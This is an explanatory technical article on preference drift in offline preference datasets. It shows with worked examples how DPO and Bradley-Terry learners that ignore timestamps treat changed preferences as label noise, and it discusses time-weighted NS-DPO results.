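# Preference drift in offline preference datasets, and why stationary learners treat it as label noise

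## Preference datasets collected over time, and learners that ignore the date

Preference drift is a change over time in the probability that people prefer one answer to another. It matters for language models because developers often train them on stored records of people's choices between two answers, and gathering enough of these records can take months or years. If people change their minds during that time, the dataset mixes labels that reflect the old preference with labels that reflect the new one. Common training methods ignore the dates that would separate them.

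*Right Now, Wrong Then* argues that changes in preferences over time look like label noise to learners that ignore the date, as though some annotators had picked the wrong answer. Seongho Son, William Bankes, Sayak Ray Chowdhury, Brooks Paige and Ilija Bogunovic posted the paper in July 2024 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025.

### How a preference dataset comes about

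A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the answer that an annotator preferred. Developers tend to ask for preferences where no single right answer exists. Nathan Lambert's examples in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* include which of two poems is better and which tone is kinder. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a language model writes both answers and human labellers choose between them. Once collection ends, the pairs form an offline dataset, which stays fixed during training.

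Collecting preference data is slow. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who needed between ten seconds and five minutes for each pair, and the whole effort took roughly nine months. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models, collects votes continuously. An early release from its operator, now called LMArena, contains 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023, each with the visitor's vote and a timestamp.

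Researchers also reuse preference datasets after the projects that produced them end. Rafailov and colleagues remark that in practice one would like to reuse public preference data instead of gathering new labels. For example, the experiments in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) include training on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which dates from 2023.

People use a trained model only after its last preference label has been collected. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states that it has historically deprecated most of its models around a year after release. Someone who uses such a model in its final month gets answers shaped by labels whose age is about a year plus the time spent on training and testing. The model needs to suit the preferences people hold when they use it, but the dataset can only record earlier ones.

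### Two formulas without a date

To learn from choices, a training method needs some account of how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a number r, its reward, which stands for how good people find that answer as a reply to the prompt. The probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is then

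P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. The prompt "How good are large language models at mathematics?" is adapted from the lay summary of *Right Now, Wrong Then*, which points out that the answer could differ greatly between 2020 and 2025. Suppose answer a is cautious (models slip on school arithmetic), answer b is confident (models solve hard competition problems), and in 2020 their rewards were 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 would pick the cautious answer. The other 27 need not have made a mistake, because the model predicts a split whenever two rewards are close. Equal rewards give 50 in 100, and a difference of 4 gives 98. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities as 2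 and 1.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the recorded choices, adjusting r to make those choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to produce answers with a high reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving far from a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this stage.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does the same job in one step. Its starting point is that the penalised problem has a known solution. The best model gives each answer its old probability under the reference model, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this relation yields the reward from the probabilities:

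r̂(x, a) = β log [ π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, π(a|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer a, and π_ref(a|x) is the probability under the reference model. A further term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards. The implicit reward r̂ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable training has made an answer. The language model's own probabilities define this reward, so no separate reward model is needed.

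Putting the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a pair in which the annotator chose a over b:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)] − β log [π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x)] )

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the value Son and colleagues use in their language-model experiments (where they write it as τ), the difference in implicit reward is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139. The predicted chance of the recorded choice rises to 0.535 and the loss falls to 0.626. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and the push is stronger when the rejected answer's implicit reward is higher relative to the chosen answer's.

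Both formulas depend only on the prompt, the two answers, which answer was chosen, and the models, so neither uses the date. The total loss averages over the pairs, so a label from the first week of collection counts as much as one from the last, and shuffling the timestamps would not change the loss. LMArena stored a timestamp with every vote, but the DPO loss has no term that uses it.

A training method of this kind is a stationary learner, meaning it assumes that one unchanging preference rule produced every label. Rafailov and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their notation, which draws all the pairs from a single preference distribution. Classic RLHF, which trains a separate reward model, and most later variants of DPO make the same assumption. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that how far annotators' responses reflect stable preferences varies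 with the task, the content and the annotator, and that the field lacks tools to measure this for a given label.

### What counts as preference drift

Machine learning has an older vocabulary for data whose source changes over time, and Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, gave it formal definitions. They write X for what a learner sees and Y for the label it has to predict. For preference data, X is a prompt with its two answers and Y is the choice between them. "Class drift" occurs between times t and u when

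P_t(Y | X) ≠ P_u(Y | X),

that is, when the same input comes to have different label probabilities. Preference drift is class drift in this sense. If 73 people in 100 would have picked the cautious answer about mathematics in 2020 and only 27 in 100 would pick it in 2025, the preference on that pair has drifted.

The change may be sudden or gradual. Webb and colleagues contrast a stock market crash with a recession, and they let the maximum duration of an abrupt change be set case by case. A two-week shift of opinion is sudden in a dataset with monthly time steps but gradual in one with daily steps. If people each switch overnight but on different dates, the share who prefer the new answer still rises gradually. Son and colleagues simulated gradual drift with survey answers from two countries. The labels followed opinion in the United States for the first third of the period and opinion in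 Germany, Japan or Brazil for the last third. In the middle third, they followed a blend that moved steadily from the first country to the second.

Preference datasets can also change in ways that are not preference drift. The most common is a change in the mix of prompts and answers, which Webb and colleagues call covariate drift. P(X) changes, but P(Y | X) may not. *Llama 2* reports that over Meta's weekly batches, the share of comparisons that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while strong preferences became rarer. Annotators' taste need not have changed, because Meta was drawing the answers from increasingly better versions of its model, so the two answers in a pair became closer in quality. The platform that collects the data can change too. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, a period in which the site launched a new interface.

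These causes are hard to separate because an archive seldom holds labels from different years for the same prompt and the same two answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) partly separates them with 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, keeping only contests between models whose versions had stayed fixed. Visitors still wrote new prompts each time, and the paper needed separate tests of whether prompts, interface or voters accounted for the results.

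Preference drift differs from disagreement between annotators at one moment. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that attributes such disagreement to ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation or a plurality of values, and not just to measurement error. If annotators split 73 to 27 on a pair in 2020 and again in 2025, their pooled preference has not drifted. It can drift without any individual changing their mind if the pool of annotators changes. Suppose older people favour one answer, younger people favour the other, and the pool grows younger. The pooled probability then moves, which counts as drift here because the definition concerns the probability across the people asked. Son and colleagues likewise list changes in the demographics of the people asked among the causes of preference drift, alongside new information and cultural trends. One person's change of answer is not enough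 to establish drift. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues put the same moral dilemmas to the same participants in several sessions. They found that some reversals fitted a changed way of deciding, while others looked like random variation, which may come from arbitrary factors such as attention or the time of day.

The word "drift" has a second use in this literature. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied how the values a model expresses change during training. They asked successive saved versions of a model about topics such as immigration and tracked how often its answers supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral. They measured change over training steps, so a model can drift in this sense even on a dataset collected in a single afternoon. Drift in people's preferences happens over calendar time, whether or not a model is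 being trained.

### A reward that depends on time

The natural repair to the Bradley-Terry model is to let the rewards depend on the date. In the dynamic Bradley-Terry model, the reward of answer a to prompt x at time t is r(x, a, t), and

P(a preferred to b at time t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t)).

In the mathematics example, suppose the cautious answer's reward falls from 2 to 1 between 2020 and 2025, while the confident answer's rises from 1 to 2. The difference goes from 1 to −1, and the probability of choosing the cautious answer falls from 0.73 to 0.27. If both rewards change at a constant rate, the public is evenly split halfway through the period.

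The idea comes from sport, where teams get better and worse. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, trace it to Fahrmeir and Tutz's 1994 analysis of tournaments, and according to *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) a version of it underlies the Glicko rating system. Fitting a separate set of rewards for every date leaves very little data for each; Bong and colleagues note that a time point may contain a single match. Some assumption therefore has to connect the dates. Bong and colleagues assume that strengths vary smoothly, so that matches close together in time can share information. Son and colleagues allow jumps and assume only a limit on the total amount of change, and they train with a loss that gives older pairs less weight. Language data are sparser than sports results in one respect, since the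 same teams meet repeatedly whereas many prompts appear only once.

### The running example

In a simplified version of one of Son and colleagues' experiments, an offline dataset holds 10,000 preference pairs spread evenly over 100 time steps, with 100 pairs at each step. The trained model is tested at the present, T = 101, just after the last label. At one time step, the change point, a new preference rule replaces the old one. Under each rule, every pair has one preferred answer, and annotators follow the rule in force at the time without error, so any contradiction in the data comes from the change alone.

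Two numbers describe the change. The changed fraction ρ is the fraction of pairs on which the old and new rules disagree, and is related to what Webb and colleagues call drift scope. The old share s is the fraction of the dataset collected before the change point. If the change occurs at step 81, steps 1 to 80 follow the old rule and s = 0.8.

Suppose also that ρ = 0.5 and that the changed pairs are spread evenly over time. The rules then disagree on 5,000 pairs, and the annotator labeled 4,000 of these before step 81. Those 4,000 labels are outdated because they were correct when the annotator gave them but contradict the preference held at T = 101. The other 1,000 changed pairs already have labels that match the new preference, and the 5,000 pairs on which the rules agree are labeled correctly whatever their date.

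In the original experiment, Son and colleagues assigned 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs to random time steps and used two existing reward models to represent the public's preferences, PairRM before the change point and ArmoRM from then on. They placed the change at step 51, 66 or 81 and varied ρ, which they write ρ_diff, from 0.5 to 1. They measured reward accuracy, the fraction of 500 test pairs on which the trained model's implicit reward ranks the currently preferred answer higher (50% for random guessing).

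## Why a learner without dates reads a changed preference as randomness

Son and colleagues state that changed preferences appear as label noise in the DPO loss, but they don't give the steps in between. The argument starts from the fact that shuffling the dates leaves this loss unchanged. For example, a dataset might show that everyone preferred the cautious answer about mathematics until 2023 and the confident one from then on. If the same dates were randomly reassigned among the labels, the dataset would instead show people contradicting each other throughout, but the same model weights would still minimise the loss.

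The order of the pairs during training could still reflect when they were labeled. If a developer trained on them in chronological order, the last updates to the weights would come from the newest labels. Developers usually shuffle the data before training, which removes this information too.

### One reward per answer, and room for chance

A stationary learner has one reward r(x, a) for each answer to a prompt, so it cannot give the cautious answer a high reward in 2020 and a low one in 2025. It has to account for the contradictory labels in some other way. The date is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context, which is information that affects people's choices but is not part of the model's input. Their examples include annotators whose preferences depend on the day of the week or the month of the year,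 while the model ignores the date.

They also describe a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot offer less of that information to everyone. Income is the hidden context in this example. In both cases the learner assigns a single score where different circumstances call for different scores, and the circumstance that is more common in the data has more influence on that score.

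That leaves chance, which the Bradley-Terry model already allows for. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out a set of assumptions that leads to the formula:

1. Every answer has a fixed true value.
2. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and picks whichever total is higher.
3. The difference between the two biases varies at random, following the same bell-shaped (logistic) distribution for all prompts and answers.

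Preference drift breaks the assumption of a fixed value. The fitted model cannot represent a change in value, so it treats the resulting disagreement as randomness. Sun and colleagues add that the same formula follows if the randomness lies in the act of comparing rather than in the annotators. A good fit therefore does not show where the disagreement came from.

### Ten labels for one pair

Suppose ten people, one after another, compare the same two answers. A stands for a choice of the cautious answer and B for a choice of the confident one. In order of date, the labels are

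AAAAAAABBB

The sequence AAAAAAABBB looks like a settled opinion followed by a change. ABAABAAABA contains the same seven As and three Bs, but it looks like a steady split.

A stationary learner gives A the same probability p every time, so the probability of either sequence is p⁷(1 − p)³. This is largest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.0022 for both. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give a formula for the Bradley-Terry estimate on a single pair, and the only thing it takes from the labels is their average. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the average is 0.4 for both sequences, which corresponds to a reward margin of 0.85 in favour of A. (The margin is the difference between the two rewards.)

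A model that uses the dates can give A a probability of 0.9 for the first seven labels and 0.1 for the last three. The original sequence then has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while the shuffled one has a probability of 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.00005, which is lower by a factor of more than 6,000.

An analyst could choose the change point and the two probabilities after seeing the labels, and the shuffled sequence would still have a probability of at most 0.0033, little better than the 0.0022 under a steady split. The same choice gives the original sequence a probability of 1. Ten labels are still weak evidence, though. Seven As and three Bs can be arranged in 120 orders, all equally likely if the preference is steady, so the three Bs would come last by chance once in 120 times.

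### Where the fitted probability settles

With unlimited data, it is possible to work out exactly what a stationary learner converges to. Let p_old be the probability that a person preferred the confident answer before the change point, and p_new the probability since then. If a share s of the labels on this pair is old, the fraction of all labels that favour the confident answer is

p̄ = s·p_old + (1 − s)·p_new

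If the learner gives the confident answer a probability p, its average loss on the pair is

−p̄ log p − (1 − p̄) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is −p̄/p + (1 − p̄)/(1 − p). It is negative when p is below p̄, zero when p equals p̄, and positive when p is above p̄. The loss is therefore lowest at p = p̄, so the learner's estimate is the pooled share.

The link with label noise is exact when opinion reverses completely, so that p_old = 1 − p_new. Substituting this into the formula for p̄ gives

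p̄ = p_new + (1 − 2p_new)·s

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, proved the same formula for a different situation. In their setting people's preferences never change, but errors turn each label the wrong way round with probability ε (they write η). Their Theorem 3.2 shows that the probability DPO converges to is

p* + (1 − 2p*)·ε

where p* is the true probability. The two expressions are identical when ε = s. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write random flips in a way that makes the reason visible: the probability of a recorded choice is (1 − ε) times its true probability plus ε times the probability of the opposite choice. After a complete reversal, the old labels follow exactly the probabilities of the opposite choice, so the old share takes the place of the flip rate. A learner trained on data with 30% old labels ends up, on this pair, where it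 would have ended up if every label were current and errors had flipped 30% of them.

Liang and colleagues state their theorem for flip rates below one half, a natural limit for errors, since annotators are seldom wrong more often than right. The algebra in their proof does not use this limit, and drift can push the flip rate above it. If opinion changed recently, most of the labels can predate the change.

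Suppose 90 people in 100 now prefer the confident answer, and 10 in 100 did before the change. The table shows the fitted probability p̄ for several shares of old data, and the reward margin it implies, log[p̄ / (1 − p̄)].

| Old share s | Fitted probability of the currently preferred answer | Fitted reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | −1.05 |

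At s = 0.3 the learner still ranks the right answer higher, but the margin is 70% smaller. At s = 0.5 it ranks the two answers equally, and at s = 0.8 it puts the answer people have abandoned first.

In DPO, the margin and β together determine how far the language model's probabilities move from the reference model's. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2.20 multiplies the reference model's odds of the confident answer over the cautious one by 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. A margin of 0.66 multiplies them by about 760. Training normally stops well before the odds change this much, but the figures show how much less the smaller margin shifts the model towards the current preference.

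### What more data cannot settle

At s = 0.3, 34 of every 100 labels favour the cautious answer. Of these, 27 date from before the change and 7 come from people who prefer the cautious answer today. Once the learner has settled on a probability of 0.66 for the other answer, each of the 34 adds the same amount to the loss, −log 0.34 = 1.08, so the loss does not distinguish outdated labels from current minority opinions.

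Different histories can also produce the same fitted probability. A value of 0.66 fits a complete reversal with 30% old labels, a stable 90–10 preference with 30% of labels flipped, or a public that has always been split 66 to 34. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) defines another kind of noise, in which annotators are less decisive, and models it by dividing the reward difference by a number ω. On this pair, ω = 3.3 would shrink the margin from 2.20 to 0.66, which also gives a probability of 0.66.

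With s = 0.8, the ambiguity works against the current preference. A stable preference for the *cautious* answer would produce exactly the same fitted value, 0.26, if 90 people in 100 held it and errors flipped one label in five. Under that interpretation, the old opinion is the true preference and the recent labels are mostly mistakes. A learner without dates has no grounds for rejecting that interpretation.

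Collecting more labels with the same mix of old and new would only make the estimate of 0.26 more precise. Echenique and colleagues found a similar limit when trying to recover a population's average preference from annotators who differ from one another. In their simulations, the error of an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit stopped falling as the sample grew, but it kept falling when they also used the time each person took to choose, which indicates how strong the preference is. For preference drift, the obvious candidate for such an extra signal is the timestamp.

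The formula for p̄ also covers partial changes, such as a shift from 60 to 90 people in 100, but for some changes no flip rate gives the same result.

### Answers that appear in several comparisons

The derivation assumes that the learner can set the probability for each pair separately. This is possible if every answer appears in only one comparison. When several answers to a prompt are compared with each other, the Bradley-Terry formula makes the probabilities depend on each other, because the margin of a over c must equal the margin of a over b plus the margin of b over c.

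Suppose people now prefer a to b and b to c, each with a margin of 2.20, and held the reverse preferences before the change. With 30% old labels, the pooled shares are 0.66 for a over b, 0.66 for b over c, and 0.70 for a over c. But the Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.79 for a over c when the first two shares are 0.66. No set of rewards matches all three shares, so the learner has to compromise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models cannot in general be represented by a single one.

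Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned rewards compromise by ranking answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer wins against the alternatives. This gives the right order in the example with a, b and c, but it can go wrong in odd ways. Shirali and colleagues demonstrate this with two equally large groups of users and three answers. The first group's rewards for the answers are 6, 1 and 4, and the second group's are 3, 9 and 4.

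The mathematics is the same if the groups are two periods that each supplied half the labels. In the later period, people prefer the second answer to the first with a probability above 0.99. In the pooled data these two answers are almost tied, so their ranking depends on how often the third answer is sampled. DPO ranks the second answer above the first if the third makes up 2% of the answers sampled for comparison, but below it if the third makes up 4%. The flip formula is therefore only a guide when comparisons share answers, because the result also depends on which answers the developer sampled.

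### When no pair has two labels

One objection is that real datasets rarely label the same pair twice. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 130 models, which used more than 1.7 million comparisons, with each model taking part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical preference dataset, each answer is compared with one other answer, once. A pair with a single label can't have conflicting labels, so p̄ is either 0 or 1.

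A learner that stored a separate reward for every answer would fit each label perfectly, outdated or not, but it would have no reward for an answer outside its training data. Reward models and language models avoid this by computing rewards from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts and are similar for similar texts. Suppose an annotator in 2020 preferred the cautious answer to "How good are large language models at mathematics?", and another in 2025 preferred the confident answer to "Can a chatbot do my algebra homework?" The two labels concern different pairs, but they push many of the same weights in opposite directions. The derivation for a single pair then applies to a group of similar pairs, with s as the share of old labels in that group.

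Im and Li analysed how flipped labels affect the error rate on new prompts. They assume that the embeddings of prompts form two clusters, and that the preferred answer in one is the rejected answer in the other. Random errors flip a fraction ε of the training labels, and training runs for a limited number of steps, as is usual in practice. Each flipped label shifts the learned boundary between the clusters, which affects predictions for unlabelled prompts. If the clusters are compact and far apart and there are enough examples, the error rate on new prompts stays close to zero until ε approaches one half. At exactly one half, the expected error rate is 50%, whatever the clusters look like.

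One experiment tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about an AI's behaviour, with flip rates from 0 to 0.5. The first set was about willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents that cannot communicate), and the second was about a desire to remove safety precautions. The average embeddings of the two kinds of statement were more than three times as far apart in the first set as in the second. Accuracy began to fall steadily at a much lower flip rate on the second set than on the first.

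The effect of drift looks smaller in these results than in the table of margins because accuracy depends only on which answer ranks higher. A model that gives the right answer a fitted probability of 0.66 still ranks it first, so it can lose most of its margin on a changed preference with little or no loss of accuracy.

Im and Li assume that every label has the same chance of being flipped. Drift doesn't meet this assumption, because after a complete reversal every label from before the change point counts as flipped and none of the later ones do. But Im and Li expect their theorem to hold for unequal chances too, with ε set to the average chance, which here is s, the share of labels from before the change point.

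A learner without dates treats a changed preference as randomness only if the date of a label is unrelated to the material being labeled. If the prompts from 2020 were all about arithmetic and those from 2025 all about calculus, a model could learn a separate preference for each topic. The labels would then hardly conflict, and the model would answer arithmetic questions in the way preferred in 2020, with full confidence.

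## How the apparent noise grows with the fraction of changed labels

When people's preference on a single pair reverses completely, the share of labels collected before the reversal acts as a flip rate. But a change of opinion rarely affects every pair in a dataset. People may change their minds about how good language models are at mathematics but not about which of two recipes is easier to follow. The apparent noise in the dataset therefore depends on how many pairs the change affected and when it happened.

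### The outdated-label rate

The outdated-label rate, q, is the fraction of all labels that are outdated. If changed pairs are equally common at every time step, a share s of them dates from before the change point, and

q = ρ × s

In the running example, ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.8, so q = 0.4, or 4,000 of the 10,000 labels. The table gives q for the three change points and four of the five values of ρ that Son and colleagues used.

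| Changed fraction ρ | Change at step 51 (s = 0.50) | Change at step 66 (s = 0.65) | Change at step 81 (s = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.455 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.585 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

For a given change point s, the fraction of outdated labels q grows in proportion to the fraction of changed pairs ρ. Every extra 10 percentage points of changed pairs adds 8 points of outdated labels when s = 0.8, and 5 points when s = 0.5.

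The lower rates in the table would not stand out in ordinary preference data. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) lists published estimates of how often preference labels disagree with a more trusted judgement. Most are between 20% and 40%. The range is 19% to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. A rate of 0.72 or 0.80 is far above that range.

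If changed pairs cluster in time, s in the formula should be the share of old labels among the changed pairs rather than in the whole dataset. For example, if few people asked about AI and mathematics before the change point and many did afterwards, perhaps only 60% of the labels on changed pairs are old, even though 80% of all labels are. With ρ = 0.5, q is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 instead of 0.4. Son and colleagues assigned pairs to time steps at random, which keeps the two shares close.

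### Accuracy in the ideal case

The changed fraction ρ determines how many pairs the change affects. The old share s determines which answer has more labels on each of those pairs. Their separate effects are easiest to see in an ideal case where annotators follow the rule of their time without error, the data are unlimited, and the learner can represent either rule.

On an unchanged pair, all the labels agree and all are still correct. The learner ranks these pairs correctly, which contributes 1 − ρ to its accuracy at the present. On a changed pair, every old label favours one answer and every new label favours the other. The pooled share for the currently preferred answer is 1 − s, so the learner ranks that answer higher only if s is below one half. At exactly one half the two answers tie, and the learner guesses correctly half the time. If ρ is the same in the test pairs as in the training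 pairs, the accuracy at the present is

- 1 if s < 1/2
- 1 − ρ/2 if s = 1/2
- 1 − ρ if s > 1/2

With s = 0.5, the accuracy is 75% at ρ = 0.5 and falls to 50% at ρ = 1. With s = 0.65, it is 50%, 30%, 10% and 0% for the four values of ρ in the table. The results are the same with s = 0.8 because a majority of any size is enough.

Counting contradictions gives the same result. The new rule contradicts the outdated labels, a fraction ρs of the data. The old rule contradicts the new labels on changed pairs, a fraction ρ(1 − s). In the running example these are 4,000 and 1,000 labels, so the old rule fits better. If ρ were 0.1, the counts would be 800 and 200, and the old rule would still fit better. Since ρ multiplies both counts, it does not affect which rule the learner adopts, only how much accuracy the learner loses by adopting the old one. The loss is 50 points at ρ = 0.5 and 10 points at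 ρ = 0.1.

A value of ρ = 0.5 is already a drastic change, because two unrelated rules would also disagree on about half of all pairs. At that point the old rule predicts the new one no better than chance. Above 0.5 the two rules disagree on most pairs, and a learner that has adopted the old rule scores below chance. For comparison, *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that an independent reward model disagreed with UltraFeedback's own labels on 22.9% of 8,000 held-out pairs.

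### Why an outdated-label rate of one half is not the threshold

With random flips, the natural threshold is a flip rate of one half. Every label has the same chance of being wrong, so the flip rate on each pair equals the rate in the whole dataset, and above one half the wrong answer has the majority on every pair. Outdated labels occur only on the changed pairs, where they make up a share s of the labels. The rate q averages over changed and unchanged pairs, so it can be well below one half even when the old answer has a large majority on every changed pair.

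In the ideal case, accuracy can therefore vary widely at the same outdated-label rate of 0.4. It is 50% if half the pairs changed and 80% of the labels are old, but 100% if every pair changed and 40% of the labels are old.

Accuracy does not change abruptly when q passes one half. With s fixed at 0.8, raising ρ from 0.60 to 0.65 raises q from 0.48 to 0.52 and lowers accuracy from 40% to 35%, the same drop as for any other 0.05 increase in ρ. With ρ fixed at 0.5, raising s from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, even though q rises only from 0.245 to 0.255.

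Because ρ cannot exceed 1, s is always at least as large as q. If q is above one half, the old answers therefore have the majority on changed pairs, but they can also have it when q is much lower. The two thresholds coincide only if every pair changed, since q then equals s.

### With few labels the fall is gradual

The sudden drop at s = 1/2 depends on unlimited data. At the other extreme, a learner could rank a new pair by copying the label of the most similar training pair. If the same preference applies to both pairs, the copied label is outdated with probability q, so the accuracy is 1 − q. In the running example that is 60%, compared with 50% for the ideal learner, which does worse because it almost always learns the majority label, and that label is outdated here.

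A learner that takes a majority vote among five similar pairs falls in between. If 80% of the labels are old, the vote still gives the new answer on about 6% of changed pairs, because at least three of the five labels happen to be recent. If 65% are old, it does so on 24%. As the number of similar pairs grows, these percentages shrink towards zero and the accuracy approaches 1 − ρ.

Studies of random flips show the same smoothing. Im and Li's theorem holds up to a flip rate that approaches one half as the number of examples N grows, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to √(log N / N). They also showed that the curve of expected error has zero curvature at one half, as an S-shaped curve does at its midpoint. Chowdhury and colleagues found that a flip rate of ε multiplies the error bound of their corrected version of DPO by a factor of order 1/(1 − 2ε). This expression is 1.7 at a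 flip rate of 20%, 5 at 40% and 10 at 45%. A flipped label pushes the model in the opposite direction to a correct one, so the average push towards the right answer is (1 − ε) − ε, or 1 − 2ε, which falls to zero at a flip rate of one half.

Experiments with language models also show performance falling slowly at low noise and faster at high noise. Gao and colleagues trained a model with 770 million parameters to summarise posts and to hold conversations. They took correct preferences from a much larger reward model and corrupted a chosen fraction of them. They measured the win rate, which is the fraction of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's answer above the answer the model gave before preference training. Below 30% noise, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30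 points. Even at 45% noise the win rate was above 50%, so training still helped.

Other work tested flip rates up to 40%, where the steepest part of the curve has barely begun. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports four sets of DPO win rates at flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%. In all four, the win rate fell more between 20% and 40% than between 0% and 20%. In one set, it fell by 5.0 points and then by another 10.6. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback fell only from 60.3% to 55.5% as the flip rate rose from 0% to 40%.

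These results suggest that doubling the noise can do much more than double the harm. For drift, a flexible learner's position on the curve depends on s, the rate of contradiction among the changed pairs. Raising ρ increases the number of pairs at that position.

### The UltraFeedback experiment

In the experiment behind the running example, Son and colleagues tested how the harm grows with ρ on a real language model. They labelled UltraFeedback pairs with the reward model PairRM before the change point and with ArmoRM after it, and tried ρ = 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0 at each of the three change points.

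All their language-model experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. They trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. Before preference training, they fine-tuned the model to imitate the preferred answers in the dataset, and every method used the result as its reference model. They measured reward accuracy.

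The paper compares ordinary DPO with its own method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which multiplies a label's weight by a discount factor of 0.95 for each time step of age. Both methods used the same pairs and reference model, so a difference in their results should come from NS-DPO's use of dates.

In this report, ρ is the fraction of pairs on which PairRM and ArmoRM prefer different answers, which is how the paper defines it when describing the dataset. The results caption calls ρ the percentage of training points "with flipped preference", which could be read as q, the fraction of training labels that are outdated. But ρ goes up to 1.0 at every change point, while q can't exceed 0.8, because even the latest change point leaves 20% of the labels after the change.

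The paper reports most of the accuracies only in plots. NS-DPO and DPO performed about equally well up to ρ = 0.7. At higher values NS-DPO was more accurate, and the gap was larger when the change point was later. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 50% throughout, while DPO increasingly failed to learn the current preferences. Across this experiment and a similar one on prompts about helpfulness and safety, the largest differences were about 20 percentage points, at high ρ with a change point close to the present.

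With 500 test pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The experiment could therefore miss a difference of a few points between the methods, but chance is very unlikely to produce a 20-point difference.

Son and colleagues describe the drift at ρ ≤ 0.7 as not significant and conclude that NS-DPO matches stationary methods when drift is trivial. At ρ = 0.7, however, the public has reversed its preference on seven pairs in ten. Equal accuracy shows that using the dates brought no visible advantage at that level, but the drift may still have lowered the accuracy of both methods.

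### Why the gap is smaller than the ideal case predicts, and appears later

In the ideal case, NS-DPO would score 100% in all these settings, because it gives the old labels less than half of the total weight even when the change comes at step 81. DPO would score 1 − ρ at the two later change points, so the gap would be 50 points at ρ = 0.5 and 100 points at ρ = 1. Son and colleagues found almost no gap at 0.5 and a gap of at most about 20 points at the top of the range.

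Imperfect generalisation can account for the size of the gap. Suppose a model that has learned a rule applies it correctly to a fraction a of unseen pairs. If it has learned the new rule, its accuracy is a. If it has learned the old rule, it is right on a fraction a of the unchanged pairs and on a fraction 1 − a of the changed ones, since on those pairs it needs to misapply the rule to be right. The difference between the two accuracies is

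a − [(1 − ρ)a + ρ(1 − a)] = ρ(2a − 1)

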